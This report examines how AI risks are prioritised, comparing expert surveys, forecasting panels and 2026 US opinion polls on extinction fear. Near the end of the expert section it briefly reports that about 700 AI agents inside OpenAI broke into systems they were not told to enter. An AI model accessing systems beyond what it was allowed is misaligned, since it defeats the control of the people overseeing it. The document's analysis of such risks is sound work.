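# Public perception, communication strategy and the prioritising of AI risks

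## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) brings many risks, from fraud today to possible human extinction, and nobody has the money, staff or time to work equally hard on all of them. People who work on AI risk therefore argue about which dangers should come first and how to decide. Some want specialists to settle the order and then explain it to everyone else. Others think little will be done until a large part of the public cares, whatever the specialists conclude.

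### What it means to prioritise a risk

Prioritising AI risks means dividing money, research, law and public attention among them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks, starts from two standard guides to risk management. Under the framework of NIST, the US standards agency, organisations have to triage because resources are finite and some risks are worse than others. The international standard ISO 31000 adds a method, which is to weight how bad a harm would be by how likely it is and allocate effort in proportion to the result.

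Disputes about priorities are often disputes about the probability that AI causes human extinction, which is very uncertain. If AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone now alive, about eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which would put extinction ahead of almost anything else a government worries about. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000 deaths, and many ordinary problems would rank above it.

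No single body divides resources among AI risks. Researchers choose what to study, and funders choose whom to pay. AI companies decide how much staff and computing power to give to safety. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Governments pass laws and pay for testing. Voters also have indirect influence through the politicians they vote for or against.

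The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policies, but its choice of which risks to cover still sets priorities. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, because they judged that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest. They left the broader concerns to others, such as a United Nations panel. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn a lot about biological weapons but little about biased hiring software.

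### The kinds of risk

Lists of AI risks vary a good deal in length. The 24 that Saeri and colleagues used come from an earlier review, which sorted 1,725 documented risks from 74 existing frameworks. Six broad kinds are enough to follow the argument:

- Loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and in the worst case humanity dies out.
- Deliberate misuse: people use AI to run scams, break into computer systems or get help with building weapons.
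- Accidents: a system fails although nobody meant harm, for example by inventing facts, writing faulty code or acting before a person can step in.
- Job loss: AI takes over work that people do for a living, and economists disagree about how far new jobs will make up for it.
- Concentration of power: a few companies, governments or individuals use AI to gain a degree of control over others that nobody can check.
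- Harm to individuals: particular people suffer discrimination, lose their privacy, become the target of fake sexual images or grow dependent on a chatbot.

Two other terms each cover several items on this list. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It usually comes up in discussions of loss of control, though a weapon built with AI's help or a permanent dictatorship would also qualify. Present harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, job loss, bias and damage to children. Much of the disagreement over priorities is between people who put existential risk first and people who put present harms first.

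### Two views

On the expert-led view, experts should decide which AI risks matter most, and public communication should follow their judgement. One reason is that the gravest dangers can be the hardest to see, since nobody has yet encountered a machine that can outthink humanity, whereas most people have had a scam call. A campaign has to use whatever moves a crowd, which may be a less serious but more compelling problem. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes this argument in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, spring 2026). Leicht worries that demands which draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, often make poor policy, and that a movement which takes up everyone's grievances will end up dropping existential risk. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy popular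 movement could damage both. Another fear is partisanship, because once one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other has a reason to oppose it. Officials also sometimes handle a grave risk without public pressure, as with the tracking of asteroids.

Supporters of broad engagement argue that reducing AI risk requires wide public attention and support, whatever experts have agreed, because specialists can be right and still lose to better-funded opponents. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported in 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, had launched that August with more than $100 million. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. McCoy expects Congress to leave out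 the concerns of people worried about extinction if they stay out of politics.

Supporters of broad engagement disagree about what to tell the public. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns people directly about extinction. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, also cares most about extinction but wants to "take side roads" to it, through people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. They differ on framing, meaning which side of a risk to emphasise, and their two approaches would produce rather different movements.

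### Three questions in one

The two definitions do not contradict each other. The expert-led view is mostly about who ranks the risks, and the broad-engagement view is about what it takes to get anything done. Someone could let experts rank the risks and then campaign nationwide for that ranking. The two sides talk past each other because the dispute mixes questions about accuracy, rights and tactics.

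People disagree about whether experts or the public judge the risks more accurately. This is a factual question, but it is hard to check because there are no past human extinctions to count. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 US voters, and asked separately how likely each risk was and how bad it would be. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and worse than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell which group was closer to the truth. Voters may be alarmist, but experts may have reasons to play down dangers that their own work creates. The experts' field also matters. They had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, which qualifies them well to judge what a model can do but much less well to judge what will happen to wages.

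Better forecasts would not settle who has the right to set priorities. Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, worked on this problem in 1989, when the disputes were about nuclear power and toxic waste. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, he argued that agencies should treat people "as citizens rather than as subjects", and that expert analysis should inform the political process without replacing it. His argument has some force for AI, because the specialists whom Saeri and colleagues consulted judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to AI developers and governments. People who bear a risk that others control have a claim to be heard, even if they forecast badly. One difficulty is that the voters of one country would be deciding for foreigners and for people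 not yet born.

People also disagree about which political strategy makes AI safer, quiet advice to officials and companies or mass pressure. The answer doesn't depend on the other two questions. A campaigner who thinks the public judges risk poorly may still want a mass campaign, because politicians count votes. Someone who believes the public has every right to decide may still expect such a campaign to backfire.

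Fiorino separated the questions in much the same way. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) summarises Fiorino's much-cited article as giving three arguments for public participation. The substantive argument is that lay judgements of risk are as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder. The normative argument is that rule by technicians is incompatible with democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. AI campaigners use a rougher version of the instrumental argument. Fiorino had in mind citizens helping an agency reach a decision, while the campaigners mostly want voters to force a reluctant government to make one.

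A person can side with experts on accuracy and with the public on rights. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of a statement that combines these positions, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A signatory who means both halves leaves it to scientists to judge whether the technology is safe, but the public could accept that judgement and still refuse.

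### Concern and salience

Both sides quote opinion polls, but some polls measure concern and others measure salience. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when a pollster asks about it. Salience is how high the issue ranks for them against other issues, for example when they decide how to vote.

Suppose a nurse tells a pollster that AI worries her a great deal. When the pollster asks what will decide her vote, she names the rent and the cost of her mother's care. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience is close to zero. A candidate who knows this has little reason to devote a speech to AI, even if every nurse in the district gives the same two answers.

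Something similar may explain a result that *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, presents as a puzzle. In a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet people carried on as before. The poll asked about likelihood, so strictly it did not measure worry, let alone what people would give up to reduce the danger. A supporter of broad engagement can read the 53% as a majority waiting for someone to organise it, while a sceptic can read it as an answer that committed respondents to nothing. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how salient AI is to the public and whether a campaign can make it more so.

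### A short timeline

- Before 2014: The worry is nearly as old as the field. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. For decades afterwards the conversation stayed among a small number of researchers, philosophers and bloggers.

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and carried the idea of existential risk from AI to general readers. According to Transformer, the book also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. That was just what advocates of discretion had feared, namely that talk of dangerously powerful machines would inspire someone to build them.

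- 2023: On 30 May, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a single sentence. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it began, and it went on to name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. This was close to the expert-led view in practice, with specialists naming a priority and the public hearing about it. But the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, gave the aim as opening up discussion of risks that people found difficult to voice, and the press release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans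 thought that AI threatened humanity's future. The sentence proposed no measures and no budget, which probably helped so many rivals to sign it.

- 2025: Parts of the field turned to general audiences. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose circle had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, published their book. Activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The superintelligence statement followed in October, with Prince Harry and the broadcaster Steve Bannon among its signatories alongside Hinton and Bengio.

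- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* put its views at over 170 million. A similar post by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, by the count of Fortune (2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was uneasy about which ideas had travelled. Of all the views of AI risk on offer, wrote Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, some of the most extreme were the ones that reached the masses.

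## Which AI risks do experts put first?

The expert-led view depends on experts having a ranking of AI risks that communication can follow. Since 2023, several teams have questioned AI researchers, risk specialists and forecasters, sometimes thousands at a time, to find one. The resulting rankings differ, partly because experts disagree and partly because the teams asked different people different questions.

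### What worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest of these surveys, run from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and received 4,260 usable responses between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but usable responses came from about 4% of the people invited. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

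One question left a blank space for the answer: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 replies and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, putting some replies into two or three. These are some of the categories:

| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, for example by criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning wrong or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
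| Job loss | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

The most common worry accounts for barely one in ten replies, so a campaign based on any worry in this list would reflect the concern of a small minority of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues focus on the bottom half of the list, where existential risk accounts for 3% of replies. They see that low share as a corrective to the AI safety field, which they think concentrates on distant and speculative dangers.

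That 3% depends on how the team divided up the categories. A reply about machines escaping human control could be counted under "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" or "safety" instead. Adding all of those to existential risk gives at most 12%, which would top the table if the other categories stayed separate. The misuse categories are just as divided, though, and nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Either way of counting puts misuse ahead, by about two to one when the related categories are combined on both sides.

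Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to be able to do. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who doubted that AGI is inevitable and 2% of those who believed it.

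The team also gave researchers a list of possible harms that the UK's Office for National Statistics had shown to members of the public in 2023. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place, the public ranked worse customer service, while the researchers ranked less social contact.

The two groups differed widely on AI's benefits. Some 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. The Pew Research Center has found a similar gap in optimism in the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons too precisely, because they set a worldwide sample of researchers against British adults surveyed a year earlier.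 However, they found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers based in Britain and those of other researchers.

### What chance researchers give extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues for AI research. It paid those who took part and got 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports how likely respondents thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey had three versions of this question, one limited to the next hundred years and another to cases where people lose control of AI. The median answer was 5% on two versions and 10% on the third.

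The average was higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% for the version of the question with no conditions attached. In the paper's own survey, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event answered an almost identical question, and their median answer was about 50%.

Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%.

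The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They say that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and excludes anyone who thinks about risk in other terms.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the London survey had the weaker sample. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, it reported no effort to measure who had declined to answer, and it dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires. (O'Donovan and colleagues kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent box.) Her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to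 accept. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans.

Grace is more convincing about sampling. That last check is hard to explain away, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire to warn about it. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right to be suspicious of the numbers themselves, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are nearly identical, yet the answers are 69 years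 apart. Grace and colleagues also say that researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The 5% is good evidence that AI researchers as a group don't dismiss extinction, but poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

### One researcher, two answers

Surveys in which 3% of researchers name existential risk and the typical researcher gives it a 5% chance can both be accurate.

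The London team asks researchers what one thing worries them most, while AI Impacts asks them for the probability of extinction. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, but are certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. If they all name fake news as their greatest worry, the London team would report that nobody put existential risk first, and AI Impacts would report a median of 5%.

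Neither answer settles what she thinks society should work on first. A 5% chance of killing everyone comes to 400 million expected deaths. Fake videos would do far less expected harm, so by her own figures extinction should come first, although she didn't name it. She might reply that she worries most about what is close, certain and partly her own profession's fault, and that the question was about worry.

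AI Impacts lists among the objections to its survey that people unused to probabilities may put the chance of extinction at 5% when they mean something much smaller, perhaps 0.01%. At 0.01%, extinction would no longer automatically rank first among AI risks.

AI researchers do not divide neatly into people who fear extinction and people who care about present harms. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of respondents thought that AI-driven misinformation, AI helping authoritarian rulers and AI worsening inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in the technology.

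Some experts would still disagree about existential risk whichever question a survey asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### What newer panels have found

Both big surveys are old by the standards of AI. Newer panels are smaller, but some of their organisers asked experts to compare risks directly.

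Saeri and colleagues ran their study of 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their minds. This procedure, known as the Delphi method, is meant to bring out any agreement among experts, but little emerged. When the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the centralisation of power, and 22% disinformation. The loss of a shared sense of reality and the emergence of dangerous capabilities in AI systems followed with just under 22% each. Saeri and colleagues describe this as "dispersion rather than consensus".

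The severity ratings were even closer. The five gravest risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, effectively a tie. The order also depended on what the experts assumed governments and companies would do. If nobody took new measures, the experts gave a 17% chance that the race between AI developers would lead to catastrophe by 2030. If organisations made cheap and sensible efforts, that fell to 7%. Environmental harm was not among the five gravest risks, but its chance of catastrophe was still 12% after those efforts, as high as for weapons or dangerous capabilities.

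Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe, so their higher percentages are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts median. A catastrophe in their study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The International AI Safety Report describes risks but does not rank them.

The most useful recent evidence may come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly questions experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers varied with the pace of progress:

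| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The same expert could therefore reasonably rank AI first among threats to humanity in the rapid scenario and below all the others combined in the slow one.

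The panel also considered smaller disasters that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%, so laypeople don't always see more danger than specialists. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and they ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. Saeri and colleagues grouped weapons and cyberattacks together, so their results can't be used to check this ranking.

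Readers also objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described one of this panel's questions, which asked panellists to predict a later judgement. The institute corrected the description.

Experts seem to expect more from AI than they did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But AI was improving faster than they expected. The median expert guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. In May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the panel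 generally underestimates the pace of progress, its low estimates for catastrophe by 2030 deserve less trust, as does any weight placed on the slow scenario.

In one of a few quick polls in autumn 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article by Playtech, reports that 30% thought it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Most still expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI. Misuse also came first in the London survey of 2024, but a far larger share of researchers took the risk from self-improving AI seriously in 2026 than had named existential risk in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of this is a real change, because Cybernews asked how plausible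 the risk was rather than what worried researchers most, its sample was small, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was getting heavy news coverage at the time.

### Who counts as an expert?

These teams chose their experts differently. The London team and AI Impacts surveyed people who write AI papers. Saeri and colleagues recruited people with experience of AI risk or governance, and let them nominate themselves and one another. The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately mixed its panel. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks. Fewer than a quarter of that panel could claim to understand neural networks from building them as academics, which matters a lot for some questions and hardly at all for others.

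All of these groups have something at stake.

Academics compete with a few rich companies for attention, staff and influence. A majority of the researchers in the London survey were concerned that industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Researchers whose work has nothing to do with giant models may see talk of superintelligence as another way for those companies to crowd everyone else out, and may dismiss it as hype.

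Company staff earn their living from AI. In the London survey, they were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about it, and almost none named environmental harm as their main worry. But people also commonly suspect that warnings of extinction are a way of boasting about how powerful the product is. In the resignation post, Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt".

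Specialists in AI risk have built their careers on the premise that the danger is real. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Each panel member also rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, where heightened concern is most likely.

Forecasters have less of a stake in any particular answer, and their record shows how accurate their past probabilities were. According to Saeri and colleagues, research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

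Social scientists tend to ask who gets hurt and who decides. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, define a risk as a threat to anything people value and conclude that policymakers should pay attention to harms that already concern the public. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and asked respondents for the probability of extinction. Each team found support for what it already thought important. This doesn't make either survey dishonest, but it lets a campaign support its preferred priorities by choosing which experts to cite.

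*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their low risk estimates might therefore deserve less weight. But counting only experts who know the AI safety arguments would bias the result upward, because people who study those arguments in depth are often those who already found them convincing.

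It makes more sense to divide the question by field, and not only between machine learning and economics. Whether an engineered virus could cause extinction, for example, is largely a question of biology. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that having the design for a virus is not enough to make one. The sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and Xing thinks failure is the likelier result. This division gives better answers about each risk, but someone still has to compare the risks with one another, and no discipline trains people to weigh a 2% chance of extinction against the certainty of widespread fraud.

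### What insiders said in 2026

The figures that reached the public in September 2026 came from individuals, not a panel. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment), backed Coxon's warning. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote in a post quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave 70%. Both estimates assumed no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal, but headlines tend to omit this condition.

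These are two people's opinions, and Hubinger's "we" is based on an impression of what colleagues think, not a poll. Their numbers are also far higher than the panels'. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance by 2050 to a catastrophe that might kill only a tenth of humanity. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying at more than twice that, in less than half the time.

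There are still reasons to listen to insiders. They work with models that outsiders have not yet seen, and some speak against their own financial interest. Coxon, for example, left two months before company shares were due to vest. But people who spend their days looking for signs that AI might act against its developers are bound to find that danger vivid, and they talk mostly to each other.

Some prominent scientists were more cautious about the number but did not reject the fear. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, offered no figure but saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and said that "nobody knows how to estimate it",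 according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. When 50 Nordic researchers and experts answered a newspaper's questions that autumn, three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

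People in the field call such a figure their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a more basic objection, telling Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove. A forecast of extinction fails that test because nobody would be left to confirm it. Some of the steps on the way to extinction are easier to check, such as whether AI agents break into systems that nobody told them to enter. The L.A. Times reports that about 700 agents inside OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026.

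## What does the public fear, and how much weight does it give to AI?

Experts disagree about which AI risks should come first, so a campaigner might look to the public for a ranking. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in September and October 2026, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation put human extinction in the headlines. Large majorities said they were worried, but far fewer said AI would weigh heavily in their vote in the midterm elections on 3 November.

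### What frightens people

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The sample was 1,202 people, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

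In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse. AI researchers also ranked misuse higher in the London survey of 2024. But the two fears overlap. Someone who expects a terrorist to build a virus with AI's help is worried about both misuse and human survival.

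Extinction ranked last in a longer list of AI risks that Ipsos asked about in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% of rising inequality and 33% of extinction. Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, but put several questions to only half of them, according to a reprint of the release, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

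Extinction could still be a major fear despite ranking last. Most respondents probably took "high risk" to mean "likely", and people who think extinction is less likely than hacking may still think it would be much worse. A third of the country is also a large share to see a high risk of extinction, given that the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5%.

Another weakness of lists is that nearly everything on them alarms people. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that, of 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025, 77% were worried about AI stirring up political chaos, 71% about permanent job losses, two-thirds about people swapping relationships for AI companions, and 61% about the electricity AI uses. When a majority worries about every item, the results give little indication of what people would have raised unprompted.

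In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people about AI and let them answer in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the main theme was the loss of human abilities. One schoolteacher feared that children would hand every difficulty to AI and never learn to think for themselves. A notable share of people mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Yam suspects that cinema had primed the public to distrust AI, as it never did with smartphones. Experts rarely rank loss of skills first among AI risks, so a campaign that followed their rankings alone could miss one of the public's strongest worries.

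### How many people expect extinction?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction run from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters. For Politico, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September and offered several levels of risk, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) sets out. Earlier in the year the magazine The Argument had polled 3,008 registered voters, with results in Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The answers look like this beside those from the two polls above:

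| Month (2026) | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Blaze Media |
| September | Almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% | Blaze Media |
| September | Almost certain, significant or moderate risk | 63% | Blaze Media |
| September | Very concerned about human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
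| September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| October | High risk of extinction | 33% | ABC News |

Most of the spread comes from which answers each pollster or headline writer counts. The three autumn polls agree quite well on the stronger answers, at 33%, 37% and 38%. About a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious prospect, and roughly another third think it possible enough to worry about.

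The larger figures are weaker evidence of a gap between the public and experts. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". A researcher who puts the chance at 5% would agree with that statement, and might well have ticked "moderate risk".

The 53% in the Yahoo News and YouGov poll of October 2025 is about twice the share in The Argument's poll of June 2026. Other measures of worry about AI rose over those months, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in wording or sample than to a sharp drop in fear.

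None of these numbers is evidence about whether extinction will happen. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes this point about the Politico poll, but also treats the poll as a sign of deep hostility to AI.

### How the question changes the answer

The method note to an April 2026 Fox News poll on AI warns that "question wording and order can influence results", and polls on AI show that the effect can be large.

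In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults to rate their concern about AI on a scale, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Around the turn of the month YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adults a list of feelings about AI and let them tick as many as applied; 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% ticked "cautious". A mildly uneasy person who has to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned" on Quinnipiac's scale probably picks the former, but can tick just "cautious" on YouGov's list.

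Polls also differ in how easily people can give no opinion. In a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, Ipsos asked 1,277 adults for Reuters about AI's impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% called it negative and 11% positive, with the other half unsure or not answering. Three weeks later, in the ABC poll, Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% good. The share of people with a positive view is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in three weeks of bad news. Many people probably had no firm view and gave one when pressed to choose.

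The choice of options can also make a policy look more or less popular. When Public First asked about pausing AI development, 48% supported a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Some people who back a pause probably want something milder and choose the closest option available. Campaigners for a moratorium and companies that prefer voluntary restraint can therefore cite the first and second polls respectively.

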